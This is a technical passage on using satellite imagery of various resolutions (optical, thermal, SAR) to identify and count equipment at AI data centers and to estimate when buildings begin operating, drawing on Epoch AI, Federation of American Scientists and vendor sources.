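Analysts can count cooling towers and fans while builders are still installing them. The dataset copied by Globaia records four of seven towers in place on one building at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, in January 2023. At a Google site in Kansas City, one building needed only four more fans in April 2026. At another Google site in Midlothian, Texas, the row had grown beyond the six towers described in the original building permit. These entries do not give the GSD of each image, but the fans are large enough to make such counts believable at either 30 cm or 50 cm.

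Finer pixels still help with measurement. Epoch AI's cooling model uses the fans' diameter as well as their number. A one-pixel error in the diameter of a 5.5 m fan is about 5% at 30 cm and 9% at 50 cm. Missing a tower is more serious, since the building in Omaha has only seven, each with two fans, and leaving one out would lower the count by 14%.

The main risk is mistaking something else for a cooling tower, as Epoch AI did with the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site. Water vapor can help distinguish them, because the moist air from a cooling tower may condense into a white plume on a cold day. Epoch AI used vapor as a sign of operation at Papillion in January 2023 and February 2024, and steam at a Google site in Lancaster, Ohio, in March 2026, all in images from the colder months. A plume is good evidence that the equipment evaporates water, but its absence on a warm day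 proves little. A plume can also hide the fans an analyst wants to count.

At 50 cm the round fan openings on cooling towers are still visible, but smaller details such as pipes, fan hubs and the gaps between blades start to disappear. Those details may help a specialist recognize an unusual design, but they are rarely needed to identify an ordinary row of towers.

### Rooftop units

Rooftop boxes are hard to classify. Some are packaged units that cool the space below, some only move air, and some are chillers, as in Melbourne. An analyst will overestimate the cooling capacity by treating every box as a chiller, or underestimate it by treating them all as ordinary ventilation.

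Fan arrangement is the most useful clue to the type of cooling unit. A grid of 20 equal openings suggests a chiller or dry cooler, while one or two openings at the end of a box suggest a packaged unit. This difference is visible at 30 cm if the fans are large enough, but at 50 cm both may look like pale rectangles with uneven shading.

Low contrast makes adjacent units even harder to separate, because data halls often have white or pale roofs and much of the equipment is white too. A half-meter gap between two units covers less than two pixels at 30 cm and one at 50 cm. Without a dark shadow in the gap, the two units can look like one. An image of the roof during construction may show the units arriving in batches, which gives the analyst a second way to count them.

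### Backup generators and gas turbines

The Federation of American Scientists describes backup generators as thin, pale rectangles with no fans on top and no strong visual features. Epoch AI adds that upright exhaust stacks may be visible.

Chillers and generators are easy to confuse at 50 cm because the fans that distinguish a chiller from a generator may be too faint to see. The analyst then has to rely on the exhaust stack and the box's length, color and position. None of these is conclusive. For example, chillers, like generators, stand in rows along the hall. At 30 cm, the fans on most chillers should at least be visible as a texture, so a smooth top is better evidence of a generator.

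Generators are usually large enough to count at either resolution. In the United States, the analyst can also check the count against an air-quality permit, because diesel generators pollute the air. These permits often list how many generators the owner plans and how powerful each one is, but an image can show that some are not there yet. In September 2025, a Google Earth image of an Amazon site in Berwick, Pennsylvania, showed that one building was still missing two generators, according to the dataset that Globaia copied.

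At other sites, individual generators may not be visible. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, they are in what Epoch AI calls a backup generator enclosure in front of each hall. If an enclosure has a roof, satellite photos cannot show how many generators are inside.

Gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have more distinctive parts. The Federation of American Scientists lists exhaust stacks that look circular from above, square gray air filters, and features shaped like mushroom caps that cast curved shadows. The turbines usually stand in a row and face the same way. The Federation used these clues to identify the turbines at Colossus.

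One turbine can be miscounted as several because its air filter, engine housing and exhaust stack may appear as separate blocks. Counting only the stacks avoids this if each turbine has one. A stack 2 m wide is about seven pixels across at 30 cm, enough to suggest a circle. At 50 cm it is four pixels across and looks much like a square box, so its shadow may be the better clue. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a stack 10 m tall casts a shadow 10 m long, or 20 pixels at 50 cm.

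### Transformers, substations and cable trenches

An outdoor substation in the United States is one of the easier things to recognize. It is a flat gray lot with thin steel frames, metal bars that carry current, and large, box-shaped transformers. The steelwork casts sharp shadows when the sun is low. A switchyard has similar steelwork but generally no transformers, so an analyst needs to identify the transformers to distinguish a substation from a switchyard.

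A large transformer is about ten pixels wide at 50 cm, which is enough to count it if it stands apart from its neighbors. Finer steelwork is affected more by the coarser resolution. A metal bar 15 cm wide covers half a pixel at 30 cm and less than a third of one at 50 cm, so it may be visible only where it contrasts strongly with the ground. Its shadow is often visible even when the bar is not. If neither is visible, an analyst could mistake a small control building for a transformer.

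Correctly identified equipment may not belong to the data center. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a substation beside a data hall may supply unrelated facilities nearby. Overhead lines or thick cables between the substation and the hall are good evidence of a connection, but many operators bury their power lines.

Transformers can't be counted in satellite images of the indoor substations found in China and the Gulf. Reasons for building substations indoors include protection from heat, the use of compact gas-insulated switchgear, and the need to contain transformer noise. Near Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the local utility's power station is inside a plain rectangular building with a white roof, so even a sharper image would not show how many transformers it contains.

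Analysts can still identify a building as a substation if power lines end there and it has no other obvious purpose. If the cables run underground, the building may look like a warehouse or a small data hall. Images taken during construction can help, because they may show the equipment bays before the roof goes on. The Federation suggests using the same approach on data halls, where the unfinished floor may show how the builders plan to arrange the rows of computer racks.

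The small transformers on concrete pads beside a hall are much harder to identify. One measuring 2 m on each side covers about seven by seven pixels at 30 cm and four by four at 50 cm. A typical 30 cm image falls short of the NIIRS rating needed to identify a transformer on a pole. A pad-mounted transformer is larger, but it is a nearly featureless box that resembles a switchgear cabinet or a waste container. An analyst may be able to identify a row of them at 30 cm by their regular spacing along the hall. A single one at 50 cm appears as little more than a square blob.

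A trench for power cables can show which substation serves which hall. A trench 1 m wide is three pixels across at 30 cm and two at 50 cm, and the shadow inside it and the soil piled beside it make it easier to see. Trenches for water pipes, drains and data cables look much the same, so an analyst should follow the trench to both ends before deciding what it is for. This is difficult at 50 cm if parked vehicles or building materials cover part of the trench.

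After the builders fill the trench, a strip of disturbed soil may remain visible until paving and landscaping cover it. At Horinger, paving and landscaping were mostly complete around one hall by June 2025, when the next hall still lacked its cooling equipment. Finding an open trench therefore depends more on having an image from the right week than on whether the image's GSD is 30 cm or 50 cm.

### Colored edges on turning fans

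A still image can show that a fan is moving. The satellite records blue, green and red light with separate rows of detectors a few millimeters apart. As the satellite travels, each row passes over the same spot at a slightly different moment. Software then lines up the color bands so that buildings match, but anything that moved in the meantime appears in a different place in each color.

Krauß (2014), in *Exploiting Satellite Focal Plane Geometry for Automatic Extraction of Traffic Flow*, used this effect to find moving vehicles and gave the delays for several satellites:

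| Satellite | Bands | Delay between them |
|---|---|---|
| WorldView-2 | Blue and red | 0.016 seconds |
| WorldView-2 | Yellow and red | 0.324 seconds |
| Pléiades | Panchromatic and color | About 0.15 seconds |
| Pléiades | Between color bands | At most about 0.025 seconds |

A moving white truck on a dark road may have a red edge on one side and a blue-green edge on the other, with white in the middle where the colors overlap. Keto et al. (2024) describe a similar effect in an image of San Diego harbor, where moving boats have a bright green leading edge. The French research laboratory CESBIO says the standard corrections for Sentinel-2 images cannot fully remove the color shifts on fast-moving cars and airplanes.

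If a cooling-tower fan 5.5 m across turns twice a second, it turns 18 degrees in 0.025 seconds and its blade tips move nearly 0.9 m. A spot covered by a pale blade in the red band may be a dark opening in the blue band, which gives the spot a reddish tint. The casing around the fan does not move, so it stays gray. On WorldView-2, the same blade tips would move about 0.55 m between the blue and red bands.

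Both movements are shorter than the width of one color pixel on these satellites, so the blades appear as a smudge of color. A large tower fan covers several color pixels, enough for the tint to show. A chiller fan is smaller than one color pixel even on the 30 cm satellites, so its color fringes should be much weaker.

An object's height can also shift its position between color bands. Krauß notes that on Pléiades, an object 300 m high shifts by about half a meter, so a fan 15 m above the ground would shift by only about 2.5 cm. Poor alignment of the color bands is a more likely cause of false fringes. If nearby roof edges have the same colored borders as the fans, the fringes are not evidence of motion.

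The absence of fringes is weaker evidence than their presence. In a WorldView-2 image of the Munich area, Krauß's program found only 51% of the 4,020 moving vehicles students had marked by hand. It usually missed vehicles that contrasted poorly with the road. Of its detections, 43% did not match a marked vehicle, although some were real vehicles the students had overlooked. These rates apply to an automatic search for traffic, not to an analyst examining fans, but poor contrast would also make dark blades over a dark opening hard to detect.

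The method has had little direct testing on fans. According to Globaia's copy of the dataset, Epoch AI judged a building at a Google data center in Arcola, Virginia, operational in June 2026 from colored fringes on the cooling towers and from direct visual verification. It is encouraging that the two agreed, but we can't tell from one site how often the method fails.

### Which Horinger buildings were running

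Epoch AI's timeline *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, uses these fringes, along with water vapor, parked cars and the state of construction, to estimate when parts of the campus started operating.

| Image date | Building | What Epoch AI saw | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | 1 | Finished structure, fringes on some tower fans | Operational |
| March 5, 2026 | 1 | Apparent vapor above some towers | Still operating |
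| March 5, 2026 | 4 | Towers installed, no vapor, crane over the building | Not operational at full capacity |
| May 12, 2026 | 4 | Finished structure, fringes on some tower fans, parked cars | Operational |
| June 7, 2026 | 2 | Finished structure, some construction equipment | Not yet counted as operational |
| August 18, 2026 | 5 | Finished structure, fringes on some tower fans | Operational |

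The March 2026 readings are especially useful because they cover both buildings on the same day. Vapor above Building 1 suggests that the weather was cold enough for plumes to form, so the lack of plumes above Building 4 is stronger evidence of low activity than it would be in summer. Building 4 could still have been running a few machines without producing a visible plume, which is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that it was not yet at full capacity.

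The new evidence lowered the estimate of Horinger's operating capacity. In early September 2026, Epoch AI still assumed that each building there began operating three months after its structure was finished. Globaia's copy of the dataset from that time lists four buildings in operation, with a combined capacity of 242 MW for computing equipment. The November timeline lists three, with 170 MW. Most of the reduction came from Building 2, whose start date moved from February 2026 to an expected start in December. Building 4's start date moved from July 2025 to May 2026.

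The September data list a Building 3 as finished in June 2026, but in the November timeline, construction of Building 3 had not begun by August. Epoch AI may have renumbered the buildings between versions, so readers would need to match them on a map before treating the discrepancy as a change at the site.

The table lists image dates, not startup dates. Building 4 could have reached normal operation at any time between March 5 and May 12, or been partly operating earlier. A fringe shows only that the fan was turning when the satellite passed over.

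Fans also turn during testing, and Epoch AI has accounted for this differently at different sites. At Meta's campus in Eagle Mountain, Utah, it saw fringes on a few fans in September 2025, judged that the buildings were still being tested, and estimated that they started 90 days later. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats fringes on many fans in a later image, together with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence of operation. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* assigns a site zero capacity despite fringes on a few fans, and the dataset assumes that the first building there started 30 days after that image. At Horinger, Epoch AI counted a building from the day of the image because "some" fans showed fringes.

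The finished structures at Horinger may justify the difference, since both Meta sites still had construction equipment around them. But Epoch AI has not published a minimum share of fans that must be turning. If the Horinger buildings were still in testing, the standards Epoch AI used for Meta would put their starting dates one to three months later.

The Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles a weak sign of activity because they show that people are on site but not what they are doing. Workers installing servers park in the same places as workers operating them. The cars outside Building 4 are more useful when combined with the fringes, because together they make an unattended equipment test a less likely explanation.

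Motionless fans do not prove that a building is idle, because operators install spare cooling units and data centers need fewer fans in cold weather. At Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, northern China, a December 2025 image appeared to show snow in the fan openings of some chillers. Epoch AI concluded that those chillers were off and that others were running, because warm exhaust would have melted the snow. At Lake Mariner in New York State, a drone video from May 2026 showed no fan movement on a building that the developer had expected to complete in March. Epoch AI noted that this suggested the building was not in use, but still counts it as operational in its dataset.

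The fringes also can't show how hard the cooling equipment is working. A fan with eight identical blades looks the same after every 45 degrees of rotation, so a turn of 18 degrees between two color bands would look the same as a turn of 63 degrees. The 170 MW at Horinger is therefore an estimate of what the operating buildings can support, and their actual use could be far lower. The fans would turn whether the servers were training an AI model, running ordinary cloud services or undergoing a test.

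## What can still be seen at 3 m and coarser?

One pixel of a 3 m image covers as much ground as 100 pixels of a 30 cm image. A single chiller or generator is barely visible, but halls, roads, cleared ground and long equipment yards still show. Analysts use the coarser images because Planet's 3 m satellites and Europe's 10 m Sentinel-2 satellites photograph a campus far more often than most analysts can afford to buy a sharp image of it. The Sentinel-2 images are also free.

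The equipment sizes in this table are the same round figures as for the sharper images. The hall, substation and road sizes are assumptions for a large campus.

| Object | Assumed size | Pixels at 3 m | Pixels at 10 m | Verdict at 3 m | Verdict at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | 2.4 × 12 m | 0.8 × 4 | 0.2 × 1.2 | Detect if contrast is good | Detect at best as a change |
| Backup generator | 3 × 12 m | 1 × 4 | 0.3 × 1.2 | Detect if contrast is good | Detect at best as a change |
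| Large transformer | 5 × 8 m | 1.7 × 2.7 | 0.5 × 0.8 | Detect | Usually lost |
| Two-lane road | 7 m wide | 2.3 across | 0.7 across | Trace | Trace if contrast is good |
| Row of 30 chillers | 12 × 107 m | 4 × 36 | 1.2 × 11 | Detect, measure length | Detect as a line |
| Substation yard | 100 × 150 m | 33 × 50 | 10 × 15 | Measure; identify from power lines or known plans | Detect, measure roughly |
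| Data hall | 100 × 300 m | 33 × 100 | 10 × 30 | Measure | Measure roughly |

### A row of chillers at 3 m

Suppose 30 chillers stand in a row, each 2.4 m wide with 1.2 m gaps between them. Their centers are 3.6 m apart, and the row is about 107 m long. At 3 m resolution, the distance between centers spans only 1.2 pixels. Counting the chillers would take more than two pixels, so their centers would have to be over 6 m apart.

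The same blur as in the fan calculation leaves less than 1% of the contrast between chillers and gaps, so the row becomes a pale strip four pixels wide. Any remaining texture comes from larger features, such as a service lane between two groups of chillers or the shadow of a pipe rack, so counting the light and dark patches would not give the number of chillers.

The length of the strip is more useful. If the analyst misplaces each end by half a pixel, the error is at most 3 m, which is less than the spacing between chillers. An older sharp image or a permit drawing may show that spacing. If it is 3.6 m, the strip holds 29 to 31 chillers. A wrong spacing causes a larger error. If the chillers are really 4.2 m apart, the same strip holds only 26.

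This method can also track the installation of a row of chillers. A strip that grows by 36 m between two images has probably gained about ten. However, builders often pour the concrete bases first, and at 3 m resolution an empty pale base can look much like a white chiller.

Cooling towers come closer to being countable. If their large fans stand 7 m apart, the spacing spans 2.3 pixels at 3 m, about the same as the spacing of chiller fans in a 50 cm image. The fans would show as a faint texture but could not be counted reliably. At PlanetScope's actual GSD of 3.7 m or more, the spacing falls below two pixels.

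### Which construction stages can be dated

The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages an analyst can follow at a new data center: site clearing, planning of the hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, cooling equipment and substations, and finally commissioning, when the operator tests and starts the equipment. The stages that change the color of a large area are the easiest to date in coarse images.

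| Stage | At 10 m | At 3 m | What a sharper image adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Date | Date | Fences, vehicles and stored materials |
| Foundations | Date if the color changes clearly | Date | Which parts are finished |
| Steel frame | Unreliable | Faint texture or shadow | Whether the frame is complete (about 50 cm) |
| Roof | Date | Date | Rooftop equipment |
| Cladding | No | No | Wall panels, from a slanted view |
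| Equipment yards | Detect large ones | Detect and measure | Type and number of units (50 cm or finer) |
| Commissioning | No | No | Vapor, or colored edges on turning fans |

Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 images to date land clearing and the appearance of buildings and roofs. The other verdicts are based on the size of the features. A cleared hectare covers 100 pixels even at 10 m, and bare soil looks very different from grass or trees. A steel beam 40 cm wide fills less than a seventh of the width of a 3 m pixel, so until the roof goes on, an image of the frame mostly shows the floor beneath it.

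At 3 m an analyst can also see smaller signs of site preparation, such as small clearings and narrow roads. *From Forest to Future Capital* (2026) uses PlanetScope images to map the building of Nusantara, Indonesia's new capital, and argues that finer pixels are essential for seeing these features, which 10 to 30 m images miss. The study supports that claim, but it compares only one cloud-free mosaic per year, so it doesn't test how precisely 3 m images can date the clearings and roads.

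The date of any construction stage lies between the last usable image that doesn't show it and the first that does. If those images are ten days apart, the date can only be narrowed to a ten-day window, however sharp the images are. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI dates the start of clearing for the first two buildings to May 31, 2024. By June 28, 2025, Building 1 looked nearly finished and had its chillers in place. A 10 m image is enough to show the clearing, but recognizing the chillers takes a much sharper one.

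A finished roof does not reliably show whether a building is running. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), Buildings 5 to 8 at Abilene were complete and roofed in March 2026, but workers were still fitting them out. Epoch AI put the campus's power for computing equipment at 421 MW then, and at 824 MW in a later entry with images up to July 27. An analyst who treated every roofed building as operational in March would have reported about twice the true capacity.

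### How change detection works

Change detection compares images of the same place over time. Software aligns the images, corrects for differences in haze and sunlight, and flags pixels that have changed more than they usually do. This can reveal an object too small to identify.

Suppose a white chiller covers 29 square meters and reflects 60% of the sunlight, and the gravel around it reflects 20%. If the chiller lies diagonally across one 10 m pixel, almost all of it fits inside, and it raises the pixel's average reflectance from 20% to about 32%. In a single image, this difference is weak evidence of new equipment, because many pixels are slightly paler than their neighbors. If the pixel was at 20% for months and then stays at 32%, something pale has probably arrived, but it could equally be a generator, a shipping container or a parked trailer.

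At 3 m, the same chiller can raise a column of pixels from 20% to 52%, and its length starts to show. If it straddles two columns, each rises to only 36%. Either change should be easy to detect, but a pale strip one pixel wide and four long isn't enough to identify the object.

False alarms can occur when rain darkens soil, when winter shadows lengthen, or when a misalignment of half a pixel makes the edge of a white roof appear to move. Waiting for the change to persist over several images removes many of these errors but delays the warning.

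Analysts can detect more in coarse images than the NIIRS ratings suggest. The rating equation gives a 3 m image about 2.4, slightly below the 2.7 listed for detecting large-scale ground clearing, yet analysts routinely detect clearing at 10 m. They can do so because they have color and an earlier image to compare, while the rating is for a single panchromatic image.

The method can fill gaps between sharp images. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) applies it to Iran's Natanz nuclear site to try to date construction between December 2019 and July 2024, when few sharp images clearly showed the changes. A statistical model used each pixel's brightness in three Sentinel-2 bands to estimate the probability that construction was present. A second step then searched for the dates when those probabilities shifted. The model was trained on a rough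 map of known construction, so the approach would be harder to apply at a site without such records.

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, supported a dataset for finding heavy construction across large areas and labeling its phases. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) combines those labels with Sentinel-2 images so that a model can examine several dates together. The target is the whole construction site, which suits 10 m pixels far better than individual machines would.

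### Khazna's data center in Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists compared images of Khazna's Ajman site, in the United Arab Emirates, with the company's announcements. Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square meters, or about 1,000 pixels at 10 m resolution.

On October 15, 2024, Khazna said the project had broken ground. A free 10 m Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. It shows the site's outline and a dark brown line inside it, which the Federation's author took as a sign of disturbed ground. A sharper Google Earth image from November 16 shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road. The Sentinel-2 image was enough to confirm that work had started, but not to identify what the workers were building.

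Khazna's next claim was harder to check. On April 21, 2025, it said the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground at the eastern end. The Federation's author treats this as proof that the steel could not have been complete, but the image predates the claim by 18 days, so later images are stronger evidence. In late May and June, workers were still laying pale material, probably concrete slabs, over the dark foundation layer. On August 22, the thin metal framework was only nearing completion, and part of the eastern end was still exposed.

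Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation's author acknowledges. If it meant the building's frame, the claim was at least about four months early.

| Finding | Image | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Work had started | Sentinel-2, October 14, 2024 | 10 m |
| The dark line was a road | Google Earth, November 16, 2024 | Finer than 10 m |
| Foundations were unfinished | Google Earth, April 3, 2025 | Probably 3 m |
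| The steel frame was unfinished | Google Earth, August 22, 2025 | About 50 cm |
| The roof had advanced significantly | Sentinel-2, November 13, 2025 | 10 m |

The resolutions for the three Google Earth findings are estimates based on the size of the features, because Google does not display the exact resolution of its images. By these estimates, 10 m Sentinel-2 images alone would probably have been enough to confirm the ground-breaking but not to test the claim about steel.

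Sentinel-2 images might still have shown a more important delay. Khazna originally said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase. A building that still has no roof near the end of September cannot be about to open, and a missing roof on a hall of this size is visible at 10 m.

### Using coarse images to time a sharp one

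A recent sharp image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At $1,000 each, weekly images of 20 campuses would cost just over $1 million a year, while four well-timed images of each campus would cost $80,000. In the cheaper approach, which the imaging trade calls "tip and cue", a change in a coarse image prompts an order for a sharp one.

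The analyst first records what each campus looks like in a sharp archive image, then checks new 3 m or 10 m images for changes. If a pale strip appears beside a hall and is still there in the next usable image, the analyst orders a 30 cm image to identify and count the units. The coarse images show when the strip appeared, but the count applies only to the day of the 30 cm image, because more units may have arrived in between.

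Epoch AI combines the same types of image. It buys existing sharp images and orders new ones, mostly through a marketplace called SkyWatch. Local groups can do the coarse monitoring themselves. In its webinar *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), the nonprofit Center for Progressive Reform demonstrated a script that downloads Sentinel-2 images of a chosen place from two periods. Users can then trace a project's boundary from a published plan and lay it over the images.

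To see the layout of a hall's floor, an analyst has to order a high-resolution image before the equipment arrives, because the image must be taken after the foundations appear and before the roof covers them. Coarse images can show when that period begins, but a cloudy week or fast construction may leave no time to order the sharper image.

Tip and cue also misses changes that coarse images don't show. White chillers added to a white roof may produce almost no change at 3 m. The same is true of new pipes, or of a unit replaced by a different kind of similar size and color. Sharp images taken on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three or six months, would catch some of these changes.

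### Thermal images at 3.5 m

Thermal images can help show whether installed equipment is running, which coarse photographs leave unclear. The British company SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched on March 30, 2026, records infrared radiation from warm surfaces by day and night. Commercial service had begun by the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026), and the World Meteorological Organization's entry *HOTSAT-2* listed the satellite as operational in July. The image marketplace UP42 offers the satellite's images for sale on its product page *SatVu*, which displays one of a data center in Abilene.

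SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026) has the clearest published comparison, using images of the Golden Pass gas terminal in Texas. The May 3 image showed no discernible heat from one gas-liquefaction unit. The July 9 image showed heat at the unit's turbine exhausts and along the full length of its rows of air coolers. These are similar to the dry coolers used at many data centers, so the method should also work there. SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, that showed heat at rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. That image came from HotSat-1, whose camera later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. SatVu sells these images, and neither example includes an error rate for data centers.

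A thermal image shows whether a row of chillers is running more reliably than it shows how many of them are running. Even directly below the satellite, a 3.5 m pixel is wider than a chiller, so the heat from neighboring units blends together. The published position of a HotSat-2 temperature image can also be off by up to 15 m in nine cases out of ten, which is more than the length of a chiller. An analyst should therefore align the buildings in the thermal image with those in a sharp photograph before assigning heat to a particular row.

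Brightness in a thermal image depends on the surface material as well as its temperature. A metal roof looks much colder than soil at the same temperature because metal emits less infrared (Vaughan, US Geological Survey, 2022). Comparing the same equipment on two dates, as at Golden Pass, avoids much of this problem, although weather and sunlight still affect the result.

HotSat-2 can work in darkness but not through thick cloud. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu promises monitoring "regardless of weather", but this is wrong for a thermal camera. Water droplets in a thick cloud absorb the infrared from below and emit their own, so the satellite records the temperature of the cloud. Thermal infrared can pass through haze and smoke but not clouds, according to lecture slides from the University of Northern British Columbia (UNBC, 2022). SatVu checks every image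 for cloud, and UP42's terms for a high-priority order require the customer to accept up to 100% cloud cover. High clouds are cold and usually appear as dark patches, so an analyst who failed to recognize one could mistake a running cooling yard for an idle one.

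## What does synthetic aperture radar show of the same equipment?

SAR works through cloud, and the sharpest commercial SAR satellites now offer a resolution of 25 cm or finer. That should be enough to detect most of the equipment outside a data center and count some of it. Identifying the equipment is harder, because a radar image records only how strongly surfaces reflect microwaves, and because tall buildings seem to lean over whatever is beside them.

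No published test appears to have measured how well analysts identify or count data-center equipment in SAR images. The Federation of American Scientists lists SAR as a subject for future research. Judgments about how well SAR shows chillers, generators and other equipment are therefore inferred from the viewing geometry, the US rating scale for radar images, and tests on other objects.

### How the satellite forms an image

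The satellite points its antenna to one side and sends a rapid series of microwave pulses toward the ground. Each pulse spreads over an area several kilometers wide, and the antenna records the echoes. Echoes from nearer ground arrive first, so their timing gives the distance. An echo that arrives a billionth of a second later comes from 15 cm farther away.

Timing alone cannot separate two objects at the same distance from the radar but at different points along the flight path. An ordinary radar separates them with a narrow beam, which requires a long antenna. According to ESA, the Finnish company ICEYE's satellites have a 3.2 m antenna and work at 9.65 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 3 cm. At a distance of 650 km, the beam from such an antenna is about 6 km wide.

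The satellite's motion gets around this limit. As the satellite flies past an object, the distance between them shrinks and then grows. This changes the echo's phase, the point in its cycle that the wave has reached when it returns. The object's position along the flight path determines its sequence of phase changes. A computer searches the recorded echoes for each sequence and adds up the echoes that match. The resulting image is as sharp as one from an antenna as long as the distance the satellite flew while the object was in its beam. The Alaska Satellite Facility calls this distance the synthetic aperture. ICEYE's *Imaging Modes* gives a typical collection time of 15 seconds for the company's Spot Fine mode. The satellite travels more than 110 km in that time.

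Sharpness in the other direction, away from the satellite, depends on the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in each pulse. Doerry and Bickel (2024), in *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality*, give a formula that comes to this when the processing adds no blur:

slant-range resolution = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

Resolution along the radar's slanted line of sight equals the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 600 MHz gives 25 cm and 1,200 MHz gives 12.5 cm. Resolution on flat ground equals that figure divided by the sine of the incidence angle. At 35°, where the sine is 0.574, the two bandwidths give about 44 cm and 22 cm.

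Radar's ground resolution gets coarser as the view gets steeper. At 20° the same bandwidths give 73 cm and 37 cm. In photographs, by contrast, the pixels are smallest directly below the satellite.

Radar resolution also differs from GSD. It is the smallest separation at which two equally strong reflectors can be told apart, and the pixels are usually smaller than that. ICEYE, for example, delivers its 50 cm images with 25 cm pixels. A 50 cm radar image is therefore nominally about as sharp as a 25 cm photograph, though this equivalence does not hold for most real objects.

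### What companies sell

The table lists some current modes, with figures from ICEYE's specification, Capella Space's *SAR Data Products* (2025) and Umbra's *Record-breaking resolution collected at the highest volumes*. The processor can make several images, called looks, from different parts of the same pass and average them to reduce graininess.

| Company and mode | Ground resolution | Looks | Scene size |
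|---|---|---|---|
| ICEYE Dwell Precise | 25 cm | 3 | 5 × 5 km |
| ICEYE Spot Fine | 50 cm | 5 | 5 × 5 km |
| ICEYE Spot | 1 m | 4 | 5 × 5 km |
| ICEYE Strip | 3 m | 1 | 30 × 50 km |
| Capella Spotlight Ultra | 25 cm along the flight path, 38 cm to 1.34 m across it | 5 | 5 × 5 km |
| Umbra spotlight, finest | 25 cm | 1 to 3 | 5 × 5 km |
| Umbra spotlight, 50 cm | 50 cm | 1 to 8 | 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 km |

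A 5 × 5 km scene can cover almost any AI campus. Umbra charges $3,250 for a scene of that size at 25 cm resolution with one look, and $4,900 with three. A 50 cm scene with eight looks costs $2,600 and may well show a row of generators more clearly than the 25 cm scenes.

Finer images are also on sale. ICEYE (2025) announced in September of that year that its fourth-generation satellites, with a resolution of up to 16 cm, were available commercially. According to ICEYE's *Gen5 SAR satellite*, the next generation has a bandwidth of 1,800 MHz and reaches 11 cm for governments and 16 cm for commercial customers. These are best-case figures, as ICEYE lists 11 cm at an angle of 50° but 17 cm at 30°. A bandwidth of 1,200 MHz would give the commercial figure of 16 cm at 50°, so at 35° a customer should expect about 22 cm.

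### Why 25 cm radar is not a 25 cm photograph

A patch of gravel 25 cm wide contains many small surfaces at slightly different distances from the satellite. Their echoes reinforce one another in some patches and partly cancel in others, so even a uniform surface looks grainy. This effect is called speckle. In an image with a single look, the random variation in echo strength is as large as the average strength. Averaging five looks reduces this variation to about 45% of the average strength, and averaging 12 reduces it to about 29%.

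A concrete pad that reflects 50% more light than the gravel around it is easy to see in a good photograph. In a radar image with the same contrast, speckle can hide the pad's edges, because the image contains far more noise. Averaging more looks made a single strong reflector more obvious in a simulation by Doerry and Bickel, but the extra looks take longer to collect. ICEYE needs about 3 seconds for a Spot Fine image with one look and 15 seconds for one with five.

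Smooth metal reflects microwaves like a mirror. The flat top of a container reflects the radar pulse away from the satellite, so it looks dark. Where the container's side meets flat ground at a right angle, the pulse bounces off both surfaces and returns straight to the satellite, so that edge looks bright. A generator housing may therefore appear as one bright line along its near side, with little to show where the rest of the box is.

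Some radar echoes bounce several times and make false objects appear in the image. Doerry and Bickel show a radar image of a tank that appears to have three gun barrels. The tank had one, and the other two were echoes that had also bounced off the ground. A tall exhaust stack beside a flat concrete pad could also appear more than once, so anyone counting gas turbines by their stacks could count too many. Very strong reflectors can also produce ghost images, shifted along the direction of flight. According to ICEYE's specification, these ghosts have roughly 2% of the original's strength, so one produced by a substation's steel frame would be visible on smooth pavement.

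Radar images have no natural color, so a green generator and a white chiller of the same shape look alike. Capella and ICEYE sell "colorized" images, but the colors show when during the satellite's pass each echo was strong. They help an analyst notice movement and man-made objects.

Spinning fans show up poorly in radar images because the images are computed as if nothing moves during the pass. Doerry and Bickel show the same problem with trees, whose leaves smear in the image when wind moves them. From 650 km away, an object moving toward the satellite at 1 m per second appears about 85 m from its true position along the flight path. Fan blades move much faster than that and keep changing direction, so their echoes scatter across the image. The fixed rims around the fans might still show, since a chiller's fans are about 1.2 m apart and the best resolution is far finer, but nobody appears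 to have tested this.

### A 20 m building at 35°

In a radar image, the top of a building is displaced toward the satellite, an effect called layover. Suppose a data hall is 20 m high and the incidence angle is 35°. The top of the wall facing the satellite is 20 m × cos 35°, or 16.4 m, closer to the satellite than the foot of the wall, so its echo arrives earlier. Processing places every echo at ground level, so the top of the wall appears where the ground is 16.4 m closer to the satellite than the foot of the wall is. That point is 16.4 m ÷ sin 35°, or about 29 m, in front of the building.

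The pulse cannot reach the ground for about 14 m behind the building (20 m × tan 35°). This strip, the radar shadow, contains no echoes, whatever stands there.

| Incidence angle | Ground resolution at 600 MHz | Ground resolution at 1,200 MHz | Layover of a 20 m wall | Shadow behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 73 cm | 37 cm | 55 m | 7 m |
| 35° | 44 cm | 22 cm | 29 m | 14 m |
| 50° | 33 cm | 16 cm | 17 m | 24 m |

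Layover shifts the whole roof, as well as the wall, toward the satellite in the image. The roof moves 29 m, so rooftop units near the front edge overlap the equipment yard in front of the hall. An analyst could count them as ground equipment, or see one bright patch where there are two rows at different heights.

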